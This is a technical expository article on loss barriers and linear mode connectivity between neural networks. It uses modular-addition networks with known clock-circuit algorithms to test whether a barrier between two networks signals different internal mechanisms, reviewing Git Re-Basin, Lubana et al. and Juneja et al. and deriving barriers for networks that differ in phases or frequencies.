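# Loss barriers between neural networks whose algorithms are known: modular addition and group composition as test cases

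## Modular addition networks, loss barriers and neuron permutations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's answers fit a set of examples, and the loss measures how badly they fit. Two networks with the same layout but different random starting weights usually finish training with very different weights and nearly the same loss. Each point on the straight line between those two sets of weights is another network, whose weights are a weighted average of the two sets. The loss along this line is often much higher than at either end, and this rise is called a loss barrier. Two networks are linearly connected if there is almost no barrier between them.

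Some researchers interpret a loss barrier between two networks as a sign that they work differently inside. Nobody can check this for most networks, because their inner workings aren't known in enough detail. But researchers have recovered the algorithms of a few small networks from their weights. These networks perform either modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, or group composition, which combines two operations from a fixed set (such as two shuffles of five cards) into a single operation with the same effect. Researchers can first establish whether two of these networks use the same algorithm, and then look for a barrier between them.

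### The task and two kinds of network

The sum a+b mod p is the remainder when a+b is divided by p. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses p = 113 in its main experiment, so 100+50 gives 37. Both inputs run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Each number is encoded as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 in that number's place. This encoding doesn't place 5 closer to 6 than to any other number, so the network has to learn any such order during training. There are 113 possible answers, so a random guess is right 1 time in 113. The network outputs a score, or logit, for each possible answer c, and the answer with the highest score is its prediction.

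The simpler layout has a single hidden layer. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, studied a version in which each hidden neuron picks up one weight for a and one for b, adds them, squares the sum, and sends the result to the p outputs through p further weights. Up to a constant factor,

$$f(x) = W_2\,(W_1 x)^2,$$

where x is the two one-hot vectors stacked into one, W₁ holds the incoming weights, W₂ holds the outgoing ones, and the square applies to each entry separately. N hidden neurons make 3Np weights, which for p = 113 and N = 512 is 173,568. (Gromov's plots are for p = 97, but the construction works for any p.)

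Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in language models. Its input is three symbols, a, b and an equals sign, and it turns each into a vector of 128 numbers called an embedding. Four attention heads move information about a and b to the position of the equals sign. There, 512 hidden neurons process this information, each replacing negative values with zero (the ReLU function), and an output matrix converts the result into the 113 logits. The training set was 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and training included weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero.

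Both kinds of network show grokking, meaning that they soon fit their training pairs perfectly but get the remaining pairs right only after much more training. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, test accuracy jumped to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

### Adding numbers as angles

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer represents numbers as points on a circle. The embedding places the number a at the angle 2πka/p by storing the two coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). The frequency k is a whole number, equal to the number of times the point travels round the circle as a goes from 0 to p. With p = 113, increasing a by 1 moves the point about 3.2 degrees if k = 1 and about 44.6 degrees if k = 14. In both cases the point is back where it started when a reaches 113, so the angles wrap around just as addition modulo 113 does.

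What remains is to add two angles when only their coordinates are available. With w = 2πk/p, a standard identity does this:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

and a similar one gives the sine. Both need products of a wave in a with a wave in b. A squaring neuron supplies them, since (u+v)² contains the term 2uv; in the transformer the attention heads and the ReLU neurons together produce approximately the same products. The output weights then give each candidate c a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum exactly when c = a+b mod p. Researchers call this recipe the clock circuit, to tell it apart from the pizza circuit, which averages the two embeddings first.

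One frequency would in principle be enough to identify the right answer, but the margin would be very small. The right answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer cos(2π/113), or 0.9985. Nanda and colleagues' main network added waves of five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which makes the margin much larger. If all five waves had equal height, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 places away, would score about 2.59.

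The frequency k = 0 gives a constant, which leaves k = 1 to 112. Of these, k and 113−k give the same cosine, and the same sine with its sign flipped, so a network can build the same functions from either. This leaves (113−1)/2 = 56 distinct frequencies. Because 113 is prime, each of them maps the inputs 0 to 112 onto the same 113 points of the circle in a different order, so any of them can be used for addition.

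Neurons that share a frequency can differ in phase, the shift φ in cos(2πka/p + φ). Gromov's network depends on this spread because squaring produces unwanted terms alongside the useful product, and these cancel when the network sums the outputs of many neurons with scattered phases.

### Measuring a barrier

Write θ_A and θ_B for the full lists of weights of two networks and L(θ) for the loss of the network with weights θ. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, defined the barrier as

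$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\; L(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B).$$

The first term is the loss at a point on the line. The other two subtract what the loss would be there if it changed evenly from one end to the other. Suppose network A has loss 0.02 and network B has 0.10, and that the networks between them come out as follows (the figures are invented):

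| α (share of A) | loss on the line | evenly interpolated loss | rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.06 | 1.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The barrier is 1.44. For comparison, a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability has a cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability) of ln 113, about 4.73.

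*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) defines the barrier slightly differently, subtracting the plain average of the two end losses. The two definitions agree when the end losses are equal. But if the loss falls evenly from 1 to 0 along the line, the plain average gives a barrier of 0.5, while the formula above gives zero. The choice of definition therefore matters when comparing a network that generalises with one that has only memorised its training pairs.

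The accuracy barrier is the same quantity with the error rate in place of the loss. If A makes no errors, B is wrong on 1% of pairs and their midpoint is wrong on 40%, the midpoint's error rate is 39.5 percentage points above the average of A and B. The two measures can differ greatly. A network whose correct answer always has a logit 10 above each of the other 112 has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.005. Halving all its logits raises the loss to about 0.56 without changing any prediction. A midpoint network with correct predictions but small logit margins would therefore show a loss barrier and no accuracy barrier.

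Two networks count as linearly connected when the loss barrier between them is below a threshold set by convention. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, describe the usual threshold as the random noise of the loss estimate. The barrier is measured only along the straight line between the two networks' weights. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) gives evidence, for addition mod 97, that curved paths of low loss can exist between independently trained networks.

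 The same paper warns against confusing such a path with a linear connection.

### Reordering neurons without changing the function

Loss barriers also appear between networks that compute the same function. For example, a network can compute |x| by adding the outputs of two ReLU neurons, one that outputs x when x is positive and one that outputs −x when x is negative. Swapping the neurons gives a second network that also computes |x|. Averaging the two networks' weights gives each neuron an incoming weight of 0, the average of 1 and −1, so the midpoint network outputs zero for every x.

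The order of the hidden neurons is arbitrary because the next layer only adds up what they send it. Moving a neuron to another position, along with its incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. In matrix form, a permutation matrix P turns W₁ into PW₁ and W₂ into W₂Pᵀ. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, about 10^1166. Nothing makes two training runs arrive at the same one, so a barrier between their raw weights is almost no evidence about how the networks work. Researchers therefore align the networks before interpolating, by reordering the hidden neurons of one to match the other's as closely as possible.

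Ainsworth and colleagues gave two fast ways to do it. Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and records what each neuron outputs. If z_j is that record for neuron j, the method looks for the one-to-one pairing π that makes

$$\sum_j \lVert z^A_j - z^B_{\pi(j)} \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. Weight matching needs no inputs. For one hidden layer, with u_j for the incoming weights of neuron j and v_j for its outgoing ones, it looks for the pairing that makes

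$$\sum_j \left( u^A_j\cdot u^B_{\pi(j)} + v^A_j\cdot v^B_{\pi(j)} \right)$$

as large as possible, which is equivalent to making the distance between the two lists of weights as small as possible.

Both are assignment problems, like giving 512 workers one job each when the cost of every pairing is known. Standard algorithms find the best assignment without trying every ordering. Weight matching is harder with more hidden layers, because reordering one layer changes the best order for the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every case in reasonable time), so their method improves one layer at a time. Gromov's network has only one hidden layer, so standard algorithms can find its best order exactly.

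Even the exact optimum is only the closest match in weights, and another ordering may have a lower barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried a slower method that uses the midpoint network's loss to search for permutations, and it gave the best results, though by a fairly small margin. A barrier that remains after alignment may therefore mean that the search missed a better ordering. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues do not count a failed search as evidence either way.

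### The permutation conjecture

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), if wide enough, have no barrier between them after a suitable permutation of their neurons. SGD is the standard method of adjusting weights a little at a time on small batches of examples. The evidence for the conjecture was indirect. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, barriers between independently trained networks resembled those between randomly shuffled copies of a single network. Ainsworth and colleagues pointed out that this resemblance would also hold if every pair had a barrier that no permutation could remove.

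More directly, they found zero barrier after alignment between independently trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and between ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The ResNets had to be very wide, 32 times the normal width according to *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023). At normal width a barrier remained, and on the much larger ImageNet collection alignment cut the barrier by 67%.

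*Git Re-Basin* also contains a counterexample relevant to mechanism. The task is to tell whether a point has x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Two networks, each with two hidden layers of two neurons, solve it perfectly, but one tests x₂ before x₁ and the other tests x₁ first. None of the four possible neuron reorderings connects them linearly, and the barrier here reflects the different order of steps. But Ainsworth and colleagues set the weights by hand, and the conjecture covers only networks found by SGD.

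As of 2026, the conjecture is best supported for pairs of wide networks. Sharma and colleagues had already noted that the experiments find a separate permutation for each pair, and that there is little evidence that choosing a single ordering of each network's neurons would connect a whole collection at once. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much bigger performance drop after Git Re-Basin than the original paper did. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) describes connectivity as improving with width and degrading with depth. Recent successes with transformers use more than permutations. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reaches near-zero barriers between language models with 160 million parameters by also rotating and rescaling their internal coordinates,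 but small barriers remain at a billion parameters.

Modular addition is a limited test of the conjecture for two reasons. First, the conjecture formally states only that some sufficient width exists, without specifying it. A barrier between two networks of 512 neurons therefore cannot refute it, because 512 may be too few. Second, one can change a transformer's weights without changing its function in ways that reordering its hidden neurons cannot reproduce. For instance, one can multiply one set of weights in an attention head by an invertible matrix and undo the effect in another set. This is also true of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which makes Gromov's network the cleaner test.

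### Checking every input and reading the circuit

Modular addition has 12,769 possible inputs, so an experimenter can run all of them through every network on the line between two trained networks. The error rate is then exact, and each wrong pair adds 0.008% to it. An image classifier's loss, by contrast, is always estimated from a sample of possible pictures. Without sampling noise, small barriers are easier to detect, but the usual threshold for linear connection is based on that noise, so the experimenter has to choose a threshold and state it.

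The larger advantage is that an experimenter can tell from the weights which algorithm a network uses. A Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, picks out the frequencies in the embedding. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, it found six non-negligible frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of five. Removing those five reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits. The remaining 5% does not seem to help with the addition, since replacing the logits with the five waves alone lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. An experimenter can therefore record whether two networks share an algorithm, and which frequencies each one uses, before computing any barrier between them.

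## The claim that barriers separate mechanisms, and its evidence from text and image classifiers

Two papers argued that a loss barrier between networks is a sign of different mechanisms. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared text classifiers. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, compared image classifiers and stated the idea as a general claim.

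### Mechanisms as invariances

Photographs of cows usually have grass in them. A network can therefore recognise a cow by its shape or by the grass, and on ordinary photographs both work. To tell such networks apart, Lubana and colleagues change one attribute of the input at a time. They assume that a list of independent variables, such as shape and background, generates each input. A unit intervention sets one of these variables to a new value and leaves the others alone. A network with weights θ is invariant to interventions on variable i if they leave its average loss unchanged:

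$$L(\theta; D) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\, L(\theta; D_{i\to\alpha}),$$

where D is the original dataset and D with the subscript i→α is the same dataset with variable i set to α. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. The cow network that uses shape is invariant to a change of background and the one that uses grass is not, so their mechanisms differ.

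Lubana and colleagues claim that if two low-loss networks have no linear connection, even after allowing for the symmetries of their architecture, their mechanisms must be dissimilar. They write in their abstract that they "demonstrate" this, but they present it as a conjecture in the body of the paper.

The reverse inference, from no barrier to a shared mechanism, is a separate claim. Each inference has its own kind of counterexample (barrier here means one that remains after alignment):

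| Inference | Equivalent statement | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier implies different mechanisms | Networks with the same mechanism have no barrier | Same mechanism, but a barrier |
| No barrier implies the same mechanism | Networks with different mechanisms have a barrier | Different mechanisms, but no barrier |

Lubana and colleagues do not claim the reverse in general, and they point out that linear models violate it. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data x₁ and x₂ both always equal the right answer. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the data perfectly, and so does every point on the line between them, because the two weights add up to 1. But scrambling x₁ makes the first model's predictions wrong while leaving the second's unchanged. They consider such cases mostly theoretical, since models tend to learn all equally simple attributes at once during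 training.

### Images with a planted cue

To get networks with different mechanisms, Lubana and colleagues added an easy cue to standard image datasets. In CIFAR-10, they added a 3×3-pixel box whose position depends on the class. In CIFAR-100, the box's colour gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second. A third dataset, Dominoes, joins each CIFAR-10 image to a clothing image from the matching class of another dataset. Training favours easy cues, so a network trained on these images relies on the cue when the cue is reliable enough.

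The test images came in four versions: with the cue, without it, with a random cue, and with the right cue on a random picture. A network that uses only the cue fails when the cue is random and does well when the picture is random, while a network that ignores the cue does the opposite.

Lubana and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier, VGG-13 and ResNet-18, on images with and without cues. Between a network that used the cue and one that ignored it, the straight line always had a barrier, and activation matching did not remove it. They then tried quadratic paths,

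$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_{12} + t^2\,\theta_2,$$

where θ₁₂ is an extra set of weights that they trained until random points on the path had low loss. These paths connected the same pairs without a barrier. But the connection held only on the kind of images used to find the path, and on the altered images the networks along it behaved differently from one another. Lubana and colleagues also derive from earlier theory that a continuous low-loss path always exists between two such networks if they have enough spare neurons. A curved path is therefore no evidence of a shared mechanism.

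This experiment starts from networks known to differ, so it can only support the inference that networks with no barrier between them share a mechanism. Part of the barrier here may also be unrelated to the cue, because Ainsworth and colleagues found that alignment left a barrier even between ResNets of normal width trained on the same CIFAR-10 images.

In a second experiment relevant to both inferences, Lubana and colleagues took networks trained with the cue and trained them for another 100 passes on images without it. With small or medium learning rates (the size of each training step), the new network stayed linearly connected to the old one on images with the cue, and it still relied on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the cue. Both also happened at small learning rates if the cue had been perfectly reliable in the first round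 of training, because the network had learned nothing else it could reuse. Barriers and changes of mechanism thus appeared together, but a large learning rate also moves the weights further, which alone could make a barrier more likely.

The most direct test is a training method that creates a barrier on purpose. It fine-tunes a network on 2,500 images without the cue while adding two terms to the loss. The barrier term pushes up the loss between the new weights and the old ones, measured on images with the cue. The invariance term makes the network's internal response to each class similar with and without the cue. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for networks first trained with the cue in 70% of images (random guessing gives 10%):

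| Fine-tuning method | No cue | Cue | Random cue | Random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 74.9 | 98.8 | 16.3 | 91.1 |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| Invariance term only | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| Barrier term only | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |
| Both terms | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks still picked the class mainly from the box. With the barrier term alone, they ignored the box almost completely, as the conjecture predicts. On Dominoes, the network trained with the barrier term learned to go against the cue, so its accuracy was 74.6% without the cue but only 28.2% with it. That is also a change of mechanism, though not a useful one. The barrier term uses raw weights, whereas the conjecture is about barriers that remain after alignment.

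### A proof for a simpler network

For a much simpler network, Lubana and colleagues could prove part of the relationship. It has one hidden layer of N ReLU neurons, and its output is their average:

$$f(x;W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max(0,\; w_j\cdot x).$$

Two such networks with zero loss are linearly connected if, on every input, the same neurons are active in both. A neuron that is active at both ends of the line between the networks is active all along it, so its output changes linearly. The average of all the neurons' outputs then changes linearly too, and since it is correct at both ends, it is correct everywhere between them.

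Conversely, if a neuron switches on or off partway along the line, its output has an upward bend there. Every neuron has the same positive outgoing weight, so the bends can't cancel, and the output can't stay right along the whole line. (In Gromov's network the neurons square their inputs and the outgoing weights have both signs, so this argument does not carry over.)

Lubana and colleagues then showed that networks relying on attributes of different complexity cannot have matching active neurons, however the neurons are reordered, so such networks always have a barrier. This proves that different mechanisms imply a barrier when one is more complex than the other. The conjecture is the converse, that a barrier implies different mechanisms. Proving it for this network would require showing that networks with the same invariances always have matching active neurons after alignment.

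Two networks can have the same invariances and still be separated by a barrier, however their neurons are aligned. Suppose one network has three neurons with weights (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which add up to zero, and outputs the average of max(0, w·x) over the three weights w. A second network has the same weights with all signs flipped. Since max(0, u) − max(0, −u) = u, the two outputs differ by a third of the sum of the first network's weights times x, which is zero. The networks therefore compute the same function and have the same invariances. At x = (1, 0) both output ⅓, but the midpoint network outputs ¼ or 0, depending on which of the six neuron orders is used for alignment.

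Training can reach the weights in this example. If the data contain −x wherever they contain x, and starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, training finds each network equally often. The example is limited because its networks are small, and the conjecture concerns networks with many more neurons than they need.

Lubana and colleagues also trained networks of this kind with 512 hidden neurons. The data had two attributes, each sufficient to predict the class. A single threshold separated the classes on one attribute, while the classes alternated in five groups along the other. After alignment, two networks that relied on the five-group attribute were linearly connected, but a five-group network and one that relied on the simpler attribute were not. The results at this width were consistent with both inferences.

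### Text classifiers that take different shortcuts

Juneja and colleagues studied models without a planted cue. These were copies of BERT, a language model that Google had trained on general text, each fine-tuned on one of three tasks. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The copies for each task differed only in random choices, such as the order of the training examples.

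Such networks can score well by taking shortcuts. "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a network that only checks for shared words may predict that it does. The diagnostic set HANS contains many such pairs, and a similar set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with scrambled word order. The diagnostic sentences for CoLA came from linguistics papers not used in the training set.

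To group the networks, Juneja and colleagues used a variant of the loss barrier called the convexity gap. It is the largest barrier on any part of the line, not just between the two ends. Suppose the loss is 1.0 at both ends, falls to 0.2 a little way in from each, and rises to 0.9 in the middle (invented figures). The loss barrier is zero, because the loss never exceeds 1.0, but the convexity gap is 0.7. They estimated the loss on 512 examples at eleven points along each line, and then let a clustering algorithm split the networks into two groups by their convexity gaps. The average scores were as follows:

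| Task and score | Ordinary test: larger group | Ordinary test: smaller group | Diagnostic test: larger group | Diagnostic test: smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

(F1 and Matthews correlation both equal 1 for a perfect classifier.)

The MNLI result is the strongest. The two groups were almost equally accurate on ordinary sentences, but the smaller group, 12 of the 100 networks, misclassified nearly all the misleading pairs. Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller group as treating sentences as unordered sets of words, and the larger group as more sensitive to syntax. But even the larger group got about 70% of the misleading pairs wrong, so the groups differed in how much they relied on the shortcut.

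On QQP the groups differed by only 0.012 on the scrambled questions, and the ordinary test separated them more clearly. Juneja and colleagues concede that scrambled word order may not be the right description of the difference. On CoLA the smaller group contained only one of the 48 networks.

The groups connect low barriers with similar behaviour and high barriers with different behaviour, which gives some support to both inferences. This support is weaker for the loss barrier than for the convexity gap. With the loss barrier, the correlation between a network's position relative to the groups and its HANS accuracy was −0.49. With the convexity gap, it was −0.65 with half the sample and stronger with the full sample. Plain distance between the weights also predicted behaviour very well, so the barrier may only reflect how far apart the networks ended up.

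Misaligned neurons are less likely to explain the barrier here than between independently trained networks, because all the copies started from the same pretrained weights. Juneja and colleagues ran Ainsworth and colleagues' method within each attention head, and it left the neurons in their original order. They note that a better reordering may exist.

They also repeated the MNLI analysis with RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture but longer pretraining. They found barriers of similar size but no clear groups. So, unlike with BERT, a large barrier between two RoBERTa networks did not indicate that they used different strategies.

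### Barriers between networks that compute the same function

Later work gives more reasons to doubt that a barrier implies different mechanisms. A network with one ReLU neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 outputs x for positive x, and so does one whose weights are 100 and 0.01. Their midpoint has weights 50.5 and 0.505, so it outputs about 25.5x, and rescaling the weights by a factor larger than 100 would increase the error. Reordering neurons can't help, because each network has only one. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, use symmetries of the weights to derive cases in which the barrier between two minima has no upper limit.

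Whether the rescaled pair refutes the conjecture depends on the conjecture's wording. In the main text, Lubana and colleagues allow for all architectural symmetries, which include this rescaling, but in the appendix they allow only for permutations. They argue that the other symmetries hardly matter in practice because training favours balanced layers, especially with weight decay. That is a good answer for this pair, since weight decay would heavily penalise the weights (100, 0.01).

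This answer is less convincing for transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports that using their other symmetries in alignment can reduce or even eliminate a barrier.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) says that severe barriers are frequent on straight lines between networks, and that linear connections are typical only after shared early training or alignment. If most pairs of independently trained networks have a barrier regardless of their mechanisms, finding one is weak evidence that two networks' mechanisms differ.

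Authors who cite the claim sometimes present it as established rather than as a conjecture. Zhao and colleagues credit Lubana and colleagues with showing that a missing linear connection between networks indicates reliance on different attributes. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) is more cautious about the reverse inference and treats a linear connection only as a sign of possible similarity.

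### Behaviour instead of circuits

Juneja et al. and Lubana et al. inferred mechanisms from how networks behaved on special inputs, such as pictures with a misplaced box or sentence pairs with misleading words, without identifying an algorithm inside any network. This method can show that two networks use different information, but not whether two networks that use the same information process it in the same way.

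*Git Re-Basin* describes two hand-built networks that apply the same two tests in opposite orders. They give the same answer for every point, so they have the same invariances and count as mechanistically similar. By that definition, the barrier between them wrongly indicates that their mechanisms differ, but the indication is correct if the order of the steps counts as part of the mechanism.

Modular addition raises the same problem for trained networks. Two networks with perfect accuracy give identical answers on all 12,769 input pairs, so invariances probably cannot distinguish a clock circuit from a pizza circuit. An experimenter has to examine the weights to tell them apart.

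## Two networks that run the same algorithm on different frequencies or phases

Two networks with clock circuits can use different frequencies, or the same frequencies with different phases. Either difference changes the weights but not the algorithm, so a loss barrier between two such networks would not mean that their mechanisms differ. In Gromov's network with quadratic activations, the size of this barrier can be calculated by hand because he found a formula for weights that solve modular addition.

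### Gromov's weights

In Gromov's solution each hidden neuron has one frequency k and two phases, φ for the input a and ψ for the input b. With w = 2πk/p, the neuron's weights are

- cos(wa + φ) from the input a,
- cos(wb + ψ) from the input b,
- cos(wc + φ + ψ) to the output c.

The phases of different neurons can be chosen freely, but within a neuron the outgoing phase must be the sum of the two incoming ones. With these weights, a neuron contributes

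$$\big(\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\psi)\big)^2\cos(wc+\varphi+\psi)$$

to the score of answer c. The usual identities for products of cosines turn this expression into a sum of nine waves, each of the form height × cos(w·(combination) + phase):

| Combination of inputs and answer | Height | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| a+b−c | 1/2 | none |
| a+b+c | 1/2 | 2φ+2ψ |
| a−b+c | 1/2 | 2φ |
| a−b−c | 1/2 | −2ψ |
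| 2a−c | 1/4 | φ−ψ |
| 2b−c | 1/4 | ψ−φ |
| 2a+c | 1/4 | 3φ+ψ |
| 2b+c | 1/4 | φ+3ψ |
| c | 1 | φ+ψ |

Of the nine waves, only the one in a+b−c has no phase. When the network sums many neurons of the same frequency, the a+b−c waves all peak at the right answer and add up. The other eight are shifted differently in every neuron, so they mostly cancel. With n neurons and random phases, the a+b−c wave reaches a height of n/2, while the other eight together typically reach about √n, so 100 neurons give heights of 50 and about 10.

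Evenly spaced phases do better than random ones. If φ and ψ each take the values 0°, 120° and 240°, in all nine combinations, the eight unwanted waves cancel exactly. Nine neurons for each of the 56 frequencies make 504, so a hidden layer of 512 has room for an exact solution of addition mod 113. The 56 cosines then add up to 56 at the right answer and −½ at every wrong one.

Gromov found that trained networks come close to his formula. The differences between the sum of the incoming phases and the outgoing phase clustered tightly around zero, and more tightly with AdamW (a common variant of gradient descent) than with plain gradient descent. Trained networks also reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than networks built from the formula with random phases, because training adjusts the phases to improve the cancellation.

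The interpolation results that follow are new calculations from these weights. They are neither Gromov's results nor measurements on trained networks.

### Same frequency, different phases

Suppose interpolation pairs a neuron with phases φ and ψ with a neuron of the same frequency whose phases are larger by Δφ and Δψ. Averaging two waves of equal frequency gives another wave of that frequency, with the average phase and a lower height:

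$$\tfrac12\cos(wa+\varphi)+\tfrac12\cos(wa+\varphi+\Delta\varphi)=\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta\varphi}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(wa+\varphi+\tfrac{\Delta\varphi}{2}\big).$$

The weights for b shrink by cos(Δψ/2) in the same way, and the outgoing weights by cos((Δφ+Δψ)/2). The wanted wave is a product of all three, so at the midpoint it keeps the share

$$r=\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta\varphi}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta\psi}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta\varphi+\Delta\psi}{2}\big)$$

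of its original height. To turn this into a loss, suppose that the right answer leads every wrong one by 10 in both networks, that all pairs of neurons have the same phase gaps, and that the unwanted waves cancel. For p = 113 the midpoint then looks like this:

| Both phase gaps | Share of signal left | Lead of the right answer | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 10 | 0.005 |
| 30° | 0.81 | 8.1 | 0.034 |
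| 60° | 0.375 | 3.75 | 1.29 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 4.73 |
| random (average) | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.32 |

Small phase gaps between the two networks hardly affect the midpoint network, but at 90° it performs at chance. Gaps do less harm when they run in opposite directions for the two inputs. With a gap of +60° for a and −60° for b, the outgoing weights match exactly and the midpoint network keeps 75% of the signal.

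The last row describes two networks in their raw neuron order, if every neuron happens to meet a partner of its own frequency. A quarter of the signal survives on average, and the loss barrier is about 2.3 even though both networks run the same algorithm on the same frequencies. (Gromov trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. By that measure the midpoint's loss is about 0.56 times that of a network that outputs only zeros.)

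Alignment can repair most of this damage by pairing each neuron with one whose phases are close. How close depends on how many neurons share a frequency. In the exact solution with nine neurons per frequency, moving every φ and every ψ by 40° gives a second network with exactly the same logits, since the wanted wave has no phase and the others still cancel. Each neuron has only nine possible partners of the same frequency, and the best of them keeps 68% of the signal, so even the best reordering leaves a midpoint loss of 0.12. With a hundred evenly spread neurons per frequency, the best reordering in the same construction always keeps at least 97%, and the midpoint loss is at most 0.007.

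Part of the remaining barrier comes from a symmetry that reordering does not account for. Squaring removes the sign of its input, so multiplying all incoming weights of a neuron by −1 leaves the network's function unchanged. This adds 180° to both of the neuron's phases, φ and ψ. If alignment is also allowed to flip signs, the network with nine neurons per frequency keeps 91% of its signal and its midpoint loss falls to about 0.012.

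The two networks have the same algorithm, the same frequencies and the same outputs on every input, but a barrier of about 0.12 remains between them under every neuron order. This contradicts the strict form of Lubana and colleagues' conjecture if the conjecture allows only for permutations. The barrier is small compared with the chance loss of 4.73, so an experimenter would probably not take it for a change of mechanism, and could check by widening the network.

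### Different frequencies

When two networks share no frequency, alignment has no basis for choosing one pairing of neurons over another. Multiplying two waves of different frequencies entry by entry over the numbers 0 to 112 and adding up the results gives zero, whatever the phases. Weight matching searches for the pairing with the largest such total, so all 512! orderings score zero.

To see what the midpoint does, let a neuron of frequency k have summed input x and outgoing weight C, and let its partner of frequency l have summed input y and outgoing weight D. The midpoint neuron contributes

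$$\Big(\frac{x+y}{2}\Big)^2\cdot\frac{C+D}{2}=\frac{x^2C+y^2D}{8}+\frac{x^2D+y^2C+2xy(C+D)}{8}.$$

In the first fraction, x²C and y²D are what the two neurons contributed before. The factor of 8 arises because interpolation halves the incoming weights, which enter squared, and the outgoing weights, which enter once. Everything in the second fraction mixes the two neurons, and each wave in it has a phase that nothing offsets. If the phases are well spread, these waves cancel over many neurons. The midpoint's logits are then approximately

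$$f_{\text{mid}}\approx\frac{f_A+f_B}{8}.$$

The approximation improves with width. With random phases, the leftover interference is typically about 14% of the right answer's score at 512 neurons and about 3% at 10,000.

Suppose again that every wrong answer trails by 10 in both networks. At the midpoint it trails by (10+10)/8 = 2.5. With 112 wrong answers the loss is

$$\ln(1+112\,e^{-2.5})\approx 2.32,$$

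compared with 0.005 at the ends and 4.73 at chance. A quarter of the way along the line it is 0.88. But the right answer still has the highest score everywhere on the line, so with enough neurons the accuracy stays perfect. Multiplying the midpoint's logits by 4 turns them into the plain average of the two networks' logits and brings the lead back to 10. The loss barrier is about 2.3, the accuracy barrier is zero, and the whole loss barrier comes from the size of the logits.

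A lead of 2.5 also remained between two networks with the same frequencies and random phase gaps. Before alignment, then, the barrier is the same whether or not the networks share frequencies. The two cases differ only after alignment, because it can bring phases together but cannot change a frequency.

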